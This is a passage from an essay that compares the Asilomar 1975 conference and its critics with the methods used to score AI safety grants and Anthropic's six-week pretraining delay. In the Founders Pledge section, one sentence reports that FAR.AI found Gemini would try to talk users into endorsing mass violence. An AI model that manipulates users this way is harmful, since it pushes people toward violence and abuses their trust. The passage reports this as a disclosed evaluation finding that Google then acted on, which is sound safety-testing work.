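Grace concluded that the scientists achieved their immediate aims, but that their precautions probably averted no disaster, because the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. She also asked how much the precautions would have helped if the dangers had been real. In her example, organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance of an escape. The procedures would halve the harm from an organism that causes brief stomach aches, but would delay the harm by only about a month if the organism would destroy civilisation.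 Grace thought the scientists' precautions would have helped somewhat, but couldn't say whether they would have substantially reduced an extreme risk.

She was more confident that Asilomar had made laboratories safer in general. Rapid progress had attracted scientists with little training in handling microbes, and Fredrickson describes them working with viruses on open tables and sucking cultures into glass tubes by mouth. Berg and Church both considered better safety habits one of the conference's most important results. The evidence for this is largely their recollections, and some of the improvement may have come earlier. According to Yi, Mertz indicated that most scientists stopped sucking up cultures by mouth when they began to worry about tumour viruses in the early 1970s.

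Grace left open whether the biologists should have known in 1975 that the risks were small. She could not tell whether they would have halted a large part of their field if it had started to look seriously dangerous. They agreed to postpone a few experiments, which was a far smaller sacrifice. Berg had noticed that his colleagues readily saw the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own, and some participants believed on principle that nobody should restrict science.

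## The case that Asilomar protected scientists from outside regulation

In November 1974, three months before the Asilomar conference, David Baltimore spoke at MIT about the plans for it. *Asilomar déjà vu?* (Stevens and Newman, 2025) quotes him calling the meeting a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he was sure would constrain researchers too much. Berg later gave a similar reason, writing that scientists had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions" on molecular biology, according to *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing.

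Critics of Asilomar accept that it led to safety rules, but they argue that the biologists wrote rules for themselves to keep outsiders from regulating them. In their view, the conference's most important result was that Congress never passed a law to control the research.

### Four critics

The historian Charles Weiner heard Baltimore's talk and was impressed, but he wondered how scientists could exclude the public from something that ought to concern it. *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber, 2025) describes how Weiner's team at MIT interviewed 122 people between 1975 and 1979, including 36 who had been at Asilomar, and collected about 36,000 pages of documents. He concluded that the biologists had worried a great deal about public opinion and had tried to anticipate and control it. In his view they had turned a political issue into "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". He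 never finished his planned book, so his verdict has to be pieced together from essays such as *Is self-regulation enough today?* (1999).

Sheldon Krimsky's *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) also calls the outcome a technical fix. Krimsky used formal logic to analyse the speeches, letters and testimony of the people involved. He wanted to know whether citizens should leave decisions about the risks of new technologies to experts, and he thought Cambridge, Massachusetts, had found a better way. He had served on that city's review board and on the NIH's advisory committee, so he knew the material well but was hardly neutral. Reviewers at the time accused him of bias.

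Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) compares American and British policy from 1972 to 1982, using interviews, archives and recordings of the Asilomar conference. Wright argues that the risks remained too uncertain throughout this period for the evidence to determine policy. She therefore attributes policy to those who had power, chiefly leading researchers and, increasingly, industry. In her account, the idea that recombinant DNA was a purely technical problem started at Asilomar and became a "dogma" among molecular biologists.

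Hurlbut focuses more on how scientists have used the memory of Asilomar than on what happened there in 1975. He thinks its legacy is a model of self-regulation much more than its particular rules. In *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he and two colleagues call this model "Asilomar-in-memory". When a new technology appears, biologists cite the conference as a success, define the problem as the kind of risk they know best, and treat people who raise other concerns as ill-informed.

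The agreement among the four scholars is weaker support than it seems. Krimsky and Wright took much of their evidence from Weiner's collection, and both had ties to Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that opposed the research. Leber argues that the biases of the collection's makers carried over into the histories based on it. But the most damaging evidence is the organisers' own taped remarks, which don't depend on anyone's politics.

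### What the organisers left out

Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out any discussion of biological weapons, although he called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" (Cobb 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*). The working group on plasmids had just called for an international treaty against building altered microbes for military purposes, and wanted the conference to do the same.

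The organisers left this out of the statement. When participants asked why, Baltimore said that opinion was split and that some people had insisted it was a philosophical question about the right to free inquiry. Berg then offered a vaguer sentence saying that scientists should not do certain experiments with the containment available. It passed with only a few dissenters.

Leaving out weapons probably did little harm. An official from the American arms control agency soon told Baltimore that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered new kinds of weapon. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty but had still begun a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) reports that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the programme. A statement from the conference is very unlikely to have stopped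 them.

The conference also left the genetic engineering of human beings off its agenda, although it had worried people well before 1975. In the late-night discussion after Berg's 1971 lecture in Sicily, the students mostly wanted to argue about ethics and human engineering, and he had little chance to talk about health hazards. At Asilomar, he and the other organisers set the agenda and made it about health hazards. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* finds a similar change in the wider American debate, which from about 1975 to 1977 moved away from the limits of intervening in human nature and towards escaped microbes and who should regulate the research. The conference can't be the only reason, because journalists and politicians could have kept asking the older questions.

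Commercial use was the third big omission, and the most embarrassing. Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in 1974. Berg found out a few weeks before the conference and was horrified. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out then, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich quickly.

*CRISPR Democracy* adds that the scientists did not consider the deliberate release of engineered organisms, because they felt unable to assess the risks. The essay treats the later fights over genetically modified crops as the public reopening questions that Asilomar had closed. It is right about which subjects were neglected, but those fights were also about trade, corporate power and seed prices, and the 150 people at Asilomar probably could not have settled them in advance, whatever they discussed.

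The guest list was also narrow, and seems to have been largely Berg's personal choice. Nobody from Science for the People attended, although its members sent an open letter asking for public participation. Sydney Brenner said that most people "just read and threw away" the letter. Jonathan King, a biochemist in the group, thought that sending a single left-winger to a meeting of 150 would have been "a set-up".

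### Cambridge, 1976

People who had not been invited to Asilomar soon got a say in Cambridge. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in its biology building at P3, the second-strictest of the NIH's four containment levels. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the university announced a public meeting with a classified notice in a local newspaper, which spoke of "renovating" space and never mentioned recombinant DNA. Hardly anyone came, but several Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory, a Boston weekly wrote about it in June 1976, and one of the mayor's secretaries saw the article.

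The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had been picking fights with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. At the council's hearing he asked the scientists whether they could guarantee that there was no risk, and whether the work would be safer somewhere less crowded. He later admitted that he had "played Frankenstein to the high heavens" for the press. King made the more serious point that the NIH was regulating research it also paid for, and compared this to letting the tobacco industry write tobacco safety guidelines.

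The city's temporary ban gave a review board time to study the question. Its members, who included a nurse, a social worker and a nun, questioned experts for about five months. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with some extra precautions. The council put these recommendations into an ordinance in February. It also banned P4 research and set up a city committee to supervise the universities' safety committees.

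This is the best available evidence of what outside regulation would have been like, and it was much milder than the biologists had feared. It still hindered some research. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city forbade work he wanted to do and that the NIH allowed. Harvard's biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere until their laboratory was ready. By then the NIH had relaxed its guidelines so much that nobody used the laboratory for P3 experiments.

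Cambridge gives the critics less support on the agenda. The board insisted that scientists should not settle such matters among themselves, but it also declared the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering "beyond the scope of our charge". As a result, a group of ordinary citizens discussed safety, much as the scientists had. Leber argues that historians have made the episode into a myth of public participation, when it was mostly the same scientists having the same argument elsewhere. Harvard and MIT also ran what amounted to a publicity campaign, including letters to the mayor from Watson and Berg.

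### The bills that failed

Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts took the issue to Congress. He complained that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The NIH guidelines did not cover private companies, and the agency that enforced them also funded the research. A federal law could have fixed both weaknesses. According to Leber, Congress debated more than a dozen bills between 1976 and 1978. Scientists lobbied against the 1977 bills, and none became law.

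The critics' argument changes what Asilomar has to be compared with. People who think the conference brought about the guidelines are comparing the real 1976 with one in which biologists had no special rules, while the critics are comparing the real 1978 with one in which Congress had passed a law. Asilomar could have led to more regulation than there would have been without special rules, and less than a law would have imposed. The guidelines may even have prevented the law, because they gave Congress a reason to think that somebody was already dealing with the problem.

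Asilomar's supporters count the absence of restrictive legislation as a success. *Pathogen Security*, an article on controlling dangerous research, says that scientists avoided such legislation "by being proactive". *CRISPR Democracy* describes self-regulation as a tactic that has consistently succeeded in avoiding legislation. The two articles disagree about whether avoiding it was good.

Baltimore and Berg may be giving the conference too much credit. Their remarks are strong evidence of what the organisers wanted, but much weaker evidence that the conference achieved it. Before the biologists' letter of 1974, hardly anyone in Congress had a reason to think about recombinant DNA. By raising the alarm, the scientists probably made a law more likely, and only afterwards gave Congress an excuse not to pass one. The lobbying of 1977 was a separate effort that might have worked without Asilomar,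 though having rules already in force must have helped the lobbyists.

In 1979 the NIH began loosening its guidelines and expanded its advisory committee to include a wider range of people. *CRISPR Democracy* dismisses the committee's few public members as token representation meant to appease critics. By about 1982 the NIH had left most of the remaining oversight to universities and other local institutions.

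Supporters say the agency loosened the rules in response to evidence that the risks were small. Wright puts more weight on commercial interests and the general pressure for deregulation. Weiner objected to biologists who said they had merely been political when they raised the risks and were being scientific now that they played them down. He told a conference in 1979 that the public was bound to find this self-serving. The loosening alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because scientists who wanted fewer rules and scientists who had honestly changed their minds would have asked for the same thing.

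### Whether the agenda had to be narrow

Defenders reply that the conference could not have reached agreement if it had tried to discuss every issue. In 2000 many of its leaders returned to Asilomar for an anniversary meeting, along with historians, ethicists and officials. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) excerpts an essay in which the meeting's organiser recalls the participants' consensus that the 1975 conference had succeeded only because its organisers had deliberately kept to questions of safety. The organiser of the 2000 meeting nonetheless thought that a group dominated by scientists was "too self-interested and unrepresentative" to decide about editing human embryos.

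Another anniversary meeting, in February 2025, came close to testing this reply. About 300 people met at Asilomar, including social scientists, artists, activists and members of Indigenous groups, and their agenda ranged from biological weapons to the future of the bioeconomy. They published 27 "entreaties" rather than trying to agree on one statement, and each entreaty needed the support of only about a tenth of the participants.

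Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) explains that this mattered because the scientists of 1975 promised to restrict their own work, and the NIH could turn that promise into a rule for everyone it funded. The entreaties asked other people to act, so no regulator could turn them into rules in the same way. Even with its broad agenda, the meeting included no debate on modifying human embryos, according to Cobb, who attended.

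The comparison favours the defenders, but the two meetings differed in more than their agendas. In 1975 biologists had stopped some of their experiments and wanted to know when they could start again, so they had a strong reason to agree by the last day. The participants in 2025 didn't have that reason, because none of them was waiting for permission to resume work.

The defenders' argument also doesn't justify every omission. The working group's request for a weapons treaty was only a few lines long, and the participants easily accepted Berg's weaker version, so they might have accepted a stronger one. But Cobb's work on the people who weren't there suggests that the agreement was fragile. Berg had invited the immunologist Niels Jerne to join the organising committee, but Jerne never took part. He seems to have believed that scientists should be free to follow their curiosity without regulations.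 Cobb thinks that Jerne's presence might have strengthened the opponents of any declaration, who included Watson.

*Pathogen Security*, like Berg and Singer, also defends guidelines on the grounds that they are easy to revise. This flexibility worked well for recombinant DNA, but the argument would have been much weaker if the risks had turned out to be large, because scientists and companies could have used the same flexibility to press for looser rules before anyone knew how large the risks were.

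### What changed after fifty years

The historian Luis Campos, who helped organise the 2025 anniversary meeting, told its participants that three accounts of the original were still competing. According to *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025), he said that some people saw Asilomar as a model of responsibility, others as a needless disruption of science, and the rest as an elitist attempt to escape regulation.

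Hurlbut grants that self-regulation can win scientists autonomy and public acquiescence for a while, but argues that it has bred distrust in the long run. This is plausible, and the unrest in Cambridge began only sixteen months after the conference. But people distrust biotechnology for many reasons, and nobody knows how much they would have trusted it if Congress had passed a law in 1977.

Scheffler's study changes the verdict more, because it undermines the claim that Asilomar prevented outside regulation. The claim holds for Congress, but not for the towns around Boston. Dozens followed Cambridge in passing their own rules on recombinant DNA, and by 2024 there were ninety. They were mostly responding to companies, which soon accounted for at least 95% of the technique's use. If Asilomar set off the Cambridge dispute, as Scheffler argues, it led to much of the outside regulation that its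 organisers had hoped to avoid.

These rules don't seem to have done the industry much harm. When the biotechnology company Biogen was looking for an American laboratory in 1980, one of its investors warned it about Cambridge's restrictions. Biogen chose Cambridge anyway, partly to be near Harvard and MIT, and partly because the argument there was over, while neighbouring towns might still object. The city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and Biogen helped negotiate a new one.

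Another company, Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to discuss the laboratory, and the city would not give the company a permit. The company then went to Boston and, in 1982, to Cambridge. Banks later asked Cambridge's biohazards committee for proof that it had approved a company before they would lend that company money to build.

Scheffler points out that even critics such as Wright had assumed light regulation was good for scientists. Companies around Boston often benefited more from predictable rules than from lenient ones. This may not hold everywhere. Genentech chose South San Francisco partly to avoid demands for local regulation, and California's industry grew quickly. A federal law could also have been much harsher than anything a town near Boston passed. But the Boston evidence makes it harder to assume that scientists gained much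 when the 1977 bills failed.

Vellucci, the mayor who had made Harvard's laboratory famous, also changed his position, and was now interested in jobs and tax revenue. The head of Genetics Institute recalled meeting him privately before the vote on the company's new site. Vellucci explained that he would have to attack the company at the public hearing, but told him not to worry, because he wanted it in Cambridge.

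## How AI safety work is scored now

Historians could wait for archives to open before judging Pugwash and Asilomar. Funders of AI safety work have to decide within a year or two whether a project did any good, and they often have to guess before it starts. Retrospective scoring means judging the impact of past work, and prospective scoring means forecasting the impact of future work.

One critic found that the five largest institutional funders of AI safety applied no formal criteria to most applications for work on AI governance. Before running an AI policy group, the critic had spent five years refereeing grant competitions for homelessness services in about thirty American counties, where funders added up points. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance, and up to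 two for helping them raise their incomes. Anyone could look up the scores afterwards, and the critic found nothing similar at the AI safety funders. The critic had a grievance, having never learned what the policy group's donors expected for their money. But the funders saw a draft of the criticism before publication, and the critic says none of their corrections changed the conclusion.

Funders can't count the AI catastrophes that their grants prevented, and if a catastrophe happens, it will be too late to learn from it which grants to make. Evaluators therefore score something they can observe or at least estimate, and what they choose varies a lot.

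### Asking people what old grants were worth

In the early 2020s, Nuño Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, tried two ways of scoring old grants. He began with the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on risks that could end or permanently damage civilisation. He looked up what recipients of the fund's 2018 and 2019 grants had produced since, and judged whether each project had gone as well as one could have hoped. For some projects, he could not find enough public information. This method identifies projects that failed, but it doesn't measure whether a successful project needed the grant or made anybody safer.

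In 2022 he ran a more ambitious exercise on the nine AI safety grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018. He asked six friends and colleagues who knew the field and whose judgment he trusted how valuable each grant had been compared with the others, counting only the difference that the grant itself made. A grant to an excellent project could therefore be worth very little if the project would have found the money elsewhere.

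The participants first used an app to compare two grants at a time, estimating how many times more valuable one was than the other. Most then built a tree that compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, and the reference grants with one year's work by Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. They looked at their two sets of answers side by side and settled on a best guess. About a month later, most of them discussed the grants for an hour and then guessed again by dividing roughly 100 units of value among the nine grants.

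Participants gave one range for a grant's value with the app and another with the tree, each meant to be 90% certain to contain the truth. In many cases the two ranges did not overlap, as if someone had valued a grant at between 10 and 100 and then at between 500 and 1,000. Because the same person was judging the same grant, most of the difference must have come from how Sempere put the question.

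Many participants thought that one grant accounted for most of the value. One credited a grant for research on the politics of AI at the University of Oxford with 71% of the total, more than three times the share of the next best grant. The participants agreed that several grants had been close to worthless, but disagreed about how much harm a grant could have done.

Sempere found that the participants mostly agreed after the discussion, because their ranges now overlapped. For the first grant on the list, the six ranges were 48 to 90, 41 to 124, 20 to 180, 23 to 233, −16 to 54, and 0.1 to 1,000. All six include the numbers from 48 to 54, but a range from 0.1 to 1,000 overlaps with almost anything. One participant thought the grant might have done harm, while another thought it might be worth ten times the whole pot of 100 units. Some ranges also look like mistakes. A reader noticed that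 one participant's range for another grant was 250 to 320, although their middle estimate was 35.

Even real agreement might have come from the discussion rather than the facts. Sempere had also sent everyone a briefing that included some of his own opinions. He suggested checking the results against a separate group that had not heard the discussion. One participant later called the results mediocre but a good starting point for better work.

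The experiment was at least cheap. It took 20 to 40 hours of everyone's time put together, or about three to five hours per grant. Sempere reckoned that the equivalent of half to two full-time staff could rate every grant that the effective altruism movement makes in a year. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, and much of the money for AI safety has come from it.)

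For important decisions he preferred to break a project's effect into steps and put a number on each. His example was GovAI, a research centre that grew out of the Oxford programme and whose founder, Allan Dafoe, had taken a senior job at the AI company DeepMind. Sempere put the chance that somebody would build human-level AI before 2030 at 12%, the chance that this would happen in Britain at 30%, and the chance that DeepMind would be the builder at 90%. He then supposed that GovAI's influence raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%:

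0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0016

So GovAI would have lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 0.16 percentage points. Sempere's answer was half that, 0.081, apparently because he also multiplied by the 50%. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges and widened his guess about GovAI's influence at both ends, he got 0.52, more than six times his first answer.

The calculation depends mostly on the five-point rise, which Sempere guessed from Dafoe's new job. Sempere thought a better estimate might be below half a point or above five. Readers can see which number to dispute, which is much harder with a participant's feeling that one grant was worth three of another. One reviewer said the calculation was too optimistic and left out GovAI's main contribution, building up the field of AI governance.

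The Long-Term Future Fund has also commissioned some retrospective evaluations of its grants. One of its managers wrote in an online discussion that the fund was unhappy with the results, but that it ought to publish more evaluations. The discussion began when a critic complained about grants that had produced little, including some to video creators who had made hardly any videos and to researchers who had not published a paper. The manager offered to check the critic's list against the fund's internal progress reports, which outsiders can't read. The manager also regretted that the fund's most notable advocacy grants are private. A review like Sempere's, which relies on public information, would miss those grants.

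### Funders' reports on their own grants

Manifund, a charitable funding website, gives budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to experts it calls regrantors, who choose AI safety projects to support. In 2025, Richardson reviewed some of the results in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*. Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund's staff, described the verdicts as "low-confidence hot takes" and invited readers to help fund the next round.

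Its most interesting verdict is on Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. In late 2023 four regrantors gave the founders $143,200, their first research funding, to find out whether this was a promising approach to AI safety. The founders later raised much more, including $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Richardson thinks they would probably have got anyway. So the review mainly credits the grant with getting Timaeus started several months sooner. Jesse Hoogland, one of the founders, confirms this, but he also believes that early, public support played a significant part in winning the later money.

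This is like claiming that a petition got a traffic light installed three years early, and it is easier to defend than claiming that Timaeus would never have existed otherwise. To score it, someone would have to say how much the extra months were worth. Richardson lists papers, a conference and talks at three AI companies, and concludes that the approach has proved worth pursuing. However, Richardson admits to being poorly placed to judge the research.

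ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, received $37,000 from two regrantors in 2023 and 2024. Two part-time staff had been running it on $35,000 a year, so the grants added more than a year's budget. Its Substack then grew from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers. Richardson was also impressed that ChinaTalk had covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western readers had heard of it. But the review says that ChinaTalk "continued on the strong trajectory" it was already on, so it is hard to know how many of the 25,000 new subscribers came because of the grants.

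Another grant paid for the 2024 edition of a guide to AI safety research. Two regrantors gave $9,000, and Open Philanthropy added $5,000 after a staff member saw the proposal through a Manifund post. Richardson admits that the guide got about half as many votes as the previous edition on the forum that published it, and that a planned version for policymakers never appeared. Richardson also admits that Neel Nanda, one of the regrantors, thinks less of the grant than Richardson does. Richardson would still have approved it knowing all this. It is useful for a funder to describe a success in this much detail, because readers who weigh the facts differently can judge it a disappointment.

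Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants, worth almost $1.2 million in all, to groups that test AI models or help organisations coordinate. The largest, $500,000, went to a team at the research organisation FAR.AI. The team had found that Google's Gemini model would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence. After the team disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

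FAR.AI achieved that impressive result before the grant, which pays for new tests that FAR.AI is developing for the European Union's AI Office. Similarly, the American government's centre for AI testing adopted a data standard from the EvalEval Coalition before Founders Pledge gave the coalition $63,000 to build a public dashboard. These achievements are good reasons to expect the recipients to do well, but they aren't evidence of what the grants did. Founders Pledge doesn't estimate what the groups would have achieved without the grants.

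### Forecasting a project with and without a grant

FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* tries to make that missing comparison before anyone donates. In August 2026 FutureSearch, a company that uses AI to make forecasts, published forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals that had been open to donors at the end of July. The author works for FutureSearch, which sells its forecasting tool, so the study is also an advertisement.

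For each proposal, the AI estimated the chance of success if a donor gave nothing, part of what the project still needed, or all of it. The company calls this decision forecasting. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total. The software ran an average of 78 searches and read an average of 39 pages per proposal, but did not contact the applicants.

The forecaster has to estimate a grant's effect without treating the grant as a sign of quality, since donors try to pick good projects. Suppose that 60% of funded projects succeed and only 30% of unfunded ones do. If half of the funded projects would have succeeded without the money, the grants raised their success rate by only ten percentage points rather than doubling it. FutureSearch tells its software to estimate this smaller difference, which is the effect a donor can have.

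The forecast of what would happen if a donor gave nothing also includes money that others would give. If a popular project would quickly find another donor, its chance of success without the grant is high, so the grant gets little credit. By contrast, the forecast for ControlAI, an advocacy group, assumes that a large public donation would encourage other funders to give. Each of those funders could make the same kind of forecast and claim some of the same improvement, so donors can't simply add up their scores.

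FutureSearch also needed a definition of success that would work for very different projects. For a project to succeed, a named outsider must, on the public record and by the end of 2028, stake something of value on work the project did after 1 August 2026. Social media attention and passing citations don't count. The company then wrote a specific test for each proposal. ControlAI passes if its public campaign statements list 250 sitting members of parliament, drawn from the European Parliament and the G7 countries other than the United States.

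ControlAI was asking a donor for $1 million. The forecaster gave it a 39% chance of reaching 250 names without the donor's money, 54% with $250,000 and 70% with the full million. ControlAI claimed more than 125 British and 30 Canadian supporters, but the forecaster thought only 120 to 130 would meet the strict test. To reach 250, the group would need about four more names a month for 29 months. The forecaster estimated that $250,000 would add 25 to 45 names by paying for more work in Canada and Germany.

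The gain is about as large as the one from the imaginary traffic-light petition, but the ControlAI forecast covers only the signatures. Somebody else would have to estimate how much 250 signatures raise the chance of a law, and how much that law would reduce the danger.

The table shows eight of the 18 forecasts. Dividing the amount requested by the gain gives the cost of each percentage point.

| Project | What has to happen by the end of 2028 | Request | Chance without the grant | Chance with all of it | Cost per point |
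|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians listed on its statements | $1,000,000 | 39% | 70% | $32,000 |
| Apart Research | Two outside safety groups build on or cite its new research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% | $37,000 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | An outside body uses or formally cites its method for proving how a model was trained | $2,470,000 | 11% | 27% | $154,000 |
| AI Safety Camp | Safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | $5,000 |
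| Transluce | Two AI companies or government institutes document using its tools | $1,960,000 | 21% | 31% | $196,000 |
| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its letter | $450,000 | 7% | 15% | $56,000 |
| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | $196,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | $57,000 |

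FutureSearch lists the proposals by gain and warns that this is not a ranking of merit. Sorting them by cost per point changes the order a great deal. AI Safety Camp, a training programme, is in the lower half of that list but has by far the lowest cost per point of these eight. Donors can't tell from either order what to fund, because one point of ControlAI's outcome may be worth much more or much less than one point of AI Safety Camp's.

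Manifund thinks that $143,200 in 2023 got Timaeus started months early, while FutureSearch thinks that $589,000 in 2026 would raise the group's chance of success only from 46% to 49%. Both could be right, because a group that already has staff, papers and other backers may be nearly as likely to see others use its methods without another donor as with one. But the test would also leave out much of what the money might buy. If the grant let Timaeus produce three times as much good research, but two groups were going to adopt its methods anyway, the forecast would hardly change.

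At the end of 2028, people will be able to check some of these forecasts, but not the gains. If donors give ControlAI the whole million and it gets 250 names, that is some evidence for the 70%. Nobody will find out whether the 39%, the most important number in the forecast, was right, because ControlAI can't also go without the money. With enough proposals, donors could measure the gains by funding some at random and comparing them with the rest, as in a drug trial.

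FutureSearch compared its baselines with those of an ordinary AI agent, Claude Code, on three of the proposals. A baseline is the forecast for a donor who gives nothing. The two baselines for Transluce were close, at 21% and 25%. For ControlAI, Claude accepted the group's own count of its supporters and set the baseline at 55%, against FutureSearch's 39%. But Claude found useful evidence about the GPAI Policy Lab that FutureSearch had missed. The lab's head sits on a scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI law, and enforcement of the relevant rules had just begun. Claude's baseline for the lab was 28%, against FutureSearch's 11%.

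Those gaps of 16 and 17 points are larger than the gains FutureSearch forecast for ten of the 18 projects. A wrong baseline doesn't necessarily make the gain wrong, since the same mistake could raise all three forecasts for a project equally, but it does suggest that a difference of three or four points between two projects means very little. FutureSearch says its forecaster beats all the leading off-the-shelf agents on thousands of other questions, but knowing how well it predicts differences between scenarios would be more reassuring.

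The company left out proposals that didn't suit its rule, such as community resources and projects to raise public awareness. It also warns that its software gives less weight than a donor should to red flags that barely affect the chance of success. A campaign that collected all 250 names would pass the test even if it annoyed so many other politicians that a law became less likely.

### Estimating a delay in days

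In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said no safety incident had caused the delay. Pretraining should start in January, but *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may postpone it further if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by then.

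The next day, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a score for the decision. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the delay will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

The group's estimates come from a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. Better AI systems help researchers make progress faster, which in turn produces better systems. The model needs assumptions about how fast computing power will grow and how fast AI will improve at research taste, meaning judgment about which experiments to run. To score a policy, the forecasters compare when AI would reach a given level of ability with and without the policy. They don't know the right values for the assumptions, so they get a wide range of answers and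 report the median.

Postponing a model for six weeks can set Anthropic's research back by only a few days because the company has not stopped doing research. If the new model would make research 6% faster than the company's current best model does, researchers lose that 6% while they wait, which comes to about two and a half days over the 42 days. The 6% is invented, and the real calculation is much more complicated, but the example shows why the length of a pause can be a poor guide to its effect. The pause would matter more if the new model were a bigger improvement, or if the researchers also stopped working.

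Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after developing a much more capable model before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic will try this with a 14-day wait. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have more effect than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps it up while AI is speeding up its own development, because it would then apply to one new model after another. In the AI Futures Project's model, the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The estimates for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

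Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's latest model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. They explain that the effect is small because research carries on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that to gain one year, companies would have to limit the work of making AI more capable to 15% of their computing power, starting in January 2027.

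All these figures depend on assumptions that nobody can yet test. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a similar model in which AI does two kinds of research judgment, one of them much harder to train because the results are hard to measure. If AI improves at both as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, the model predicts that AI will outperform top experts at nearly everything by June 2027. If AI improves at the harder kind only a sixth as fast, the predicted date is 20 months later, in February 2029.

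The difference between two runs of a model can be more reliable than the date from either run, since a mistake about computing power, for example, affects both. But the mistakes don't cancel completely, because how much research Anthropic loses by waiting for a better model depends on how useful AI already is to researchers, and these forecasters disagree about that. "Two to three days" is therefore too precise. The conclusion that the delay is much shorter than six weeks is safer, because it assumes only that useful research continues in the meantime.

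Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was describing how much of its lead Anthropic was risking, while Lifland was estimating how much later the danger would arrive, so both can be right. Lifland also wants a general pause in AI research and an international agreement, and by that standard almost anything one company does alone will look small.

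The estimate in days also leaves out Anthropic's stated reason for the delay, which was to make the next model safer and harder to steal. It doesn't include any effect on competitors either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, other companies copy it because they want to attract the same staff. If a rival responded by improving its security, that could matter more than three days. The delay could also make things worse if rivals used the six weeks to get ahead with weaker precautions.

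The 1974 moratorium would look just as unimpressive if scored only by how long it delayed research, and not by what the biologists did with the time. Outsiders may find it easier to judge what Anthropic achieves by January than most of what AI companies do, because Amodei says the company has begun working with independent evaluators and has promised them roughly the access an employee has.

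## Whether the same outcome would have come anyway

Lifland's group could run its model with and without Anthropic's delay, but historians can't rerun the past without Pugwash or Asilomar. They know that Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and that the NIH issued guidelines, but they have to infer what would have happened if the scientists hadn't met. Verdicts on the meetings differ largely because writers make different inferences.

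Historians usually judge whether the same outcome would have come anyway by weighing rival explanations, as Evangelista did for the ABM Treaty. Their readers get a lot of evidence, but can't tell whether "crucial" means a 20% or a 90% chance that the scientists made the difference. Evaluators of AI safety work, such as Sempere and FutureSearch, more often ask people or software to estimate the difference directly, which gives readers an exact estimate but often little idea where it came from.

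Judging either case also requires deciding how much of the history to remove. Removing only the Pugwash conferences still leaves Jeremy Stone flying to Moscow to argue for a treaty. Removing every unofficial meeting between American and Soviet scientists makes the scientists look more important, but not all of the credit then belongs to Pugwash. For Asilomar, the choice is between removing only the four-day meeting in February 1975 and removing the whole campaign that began with the biologists' letters.

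It is easier to study what would have happened without Asilomar than without Pugwash. There was only one Cold War, but biologists in many countries could splice DNA, so historians can compare what different governments did. Britain is the obvious comparison because it acted as fast as the United States and wrote its own rules.

### Britain's head start

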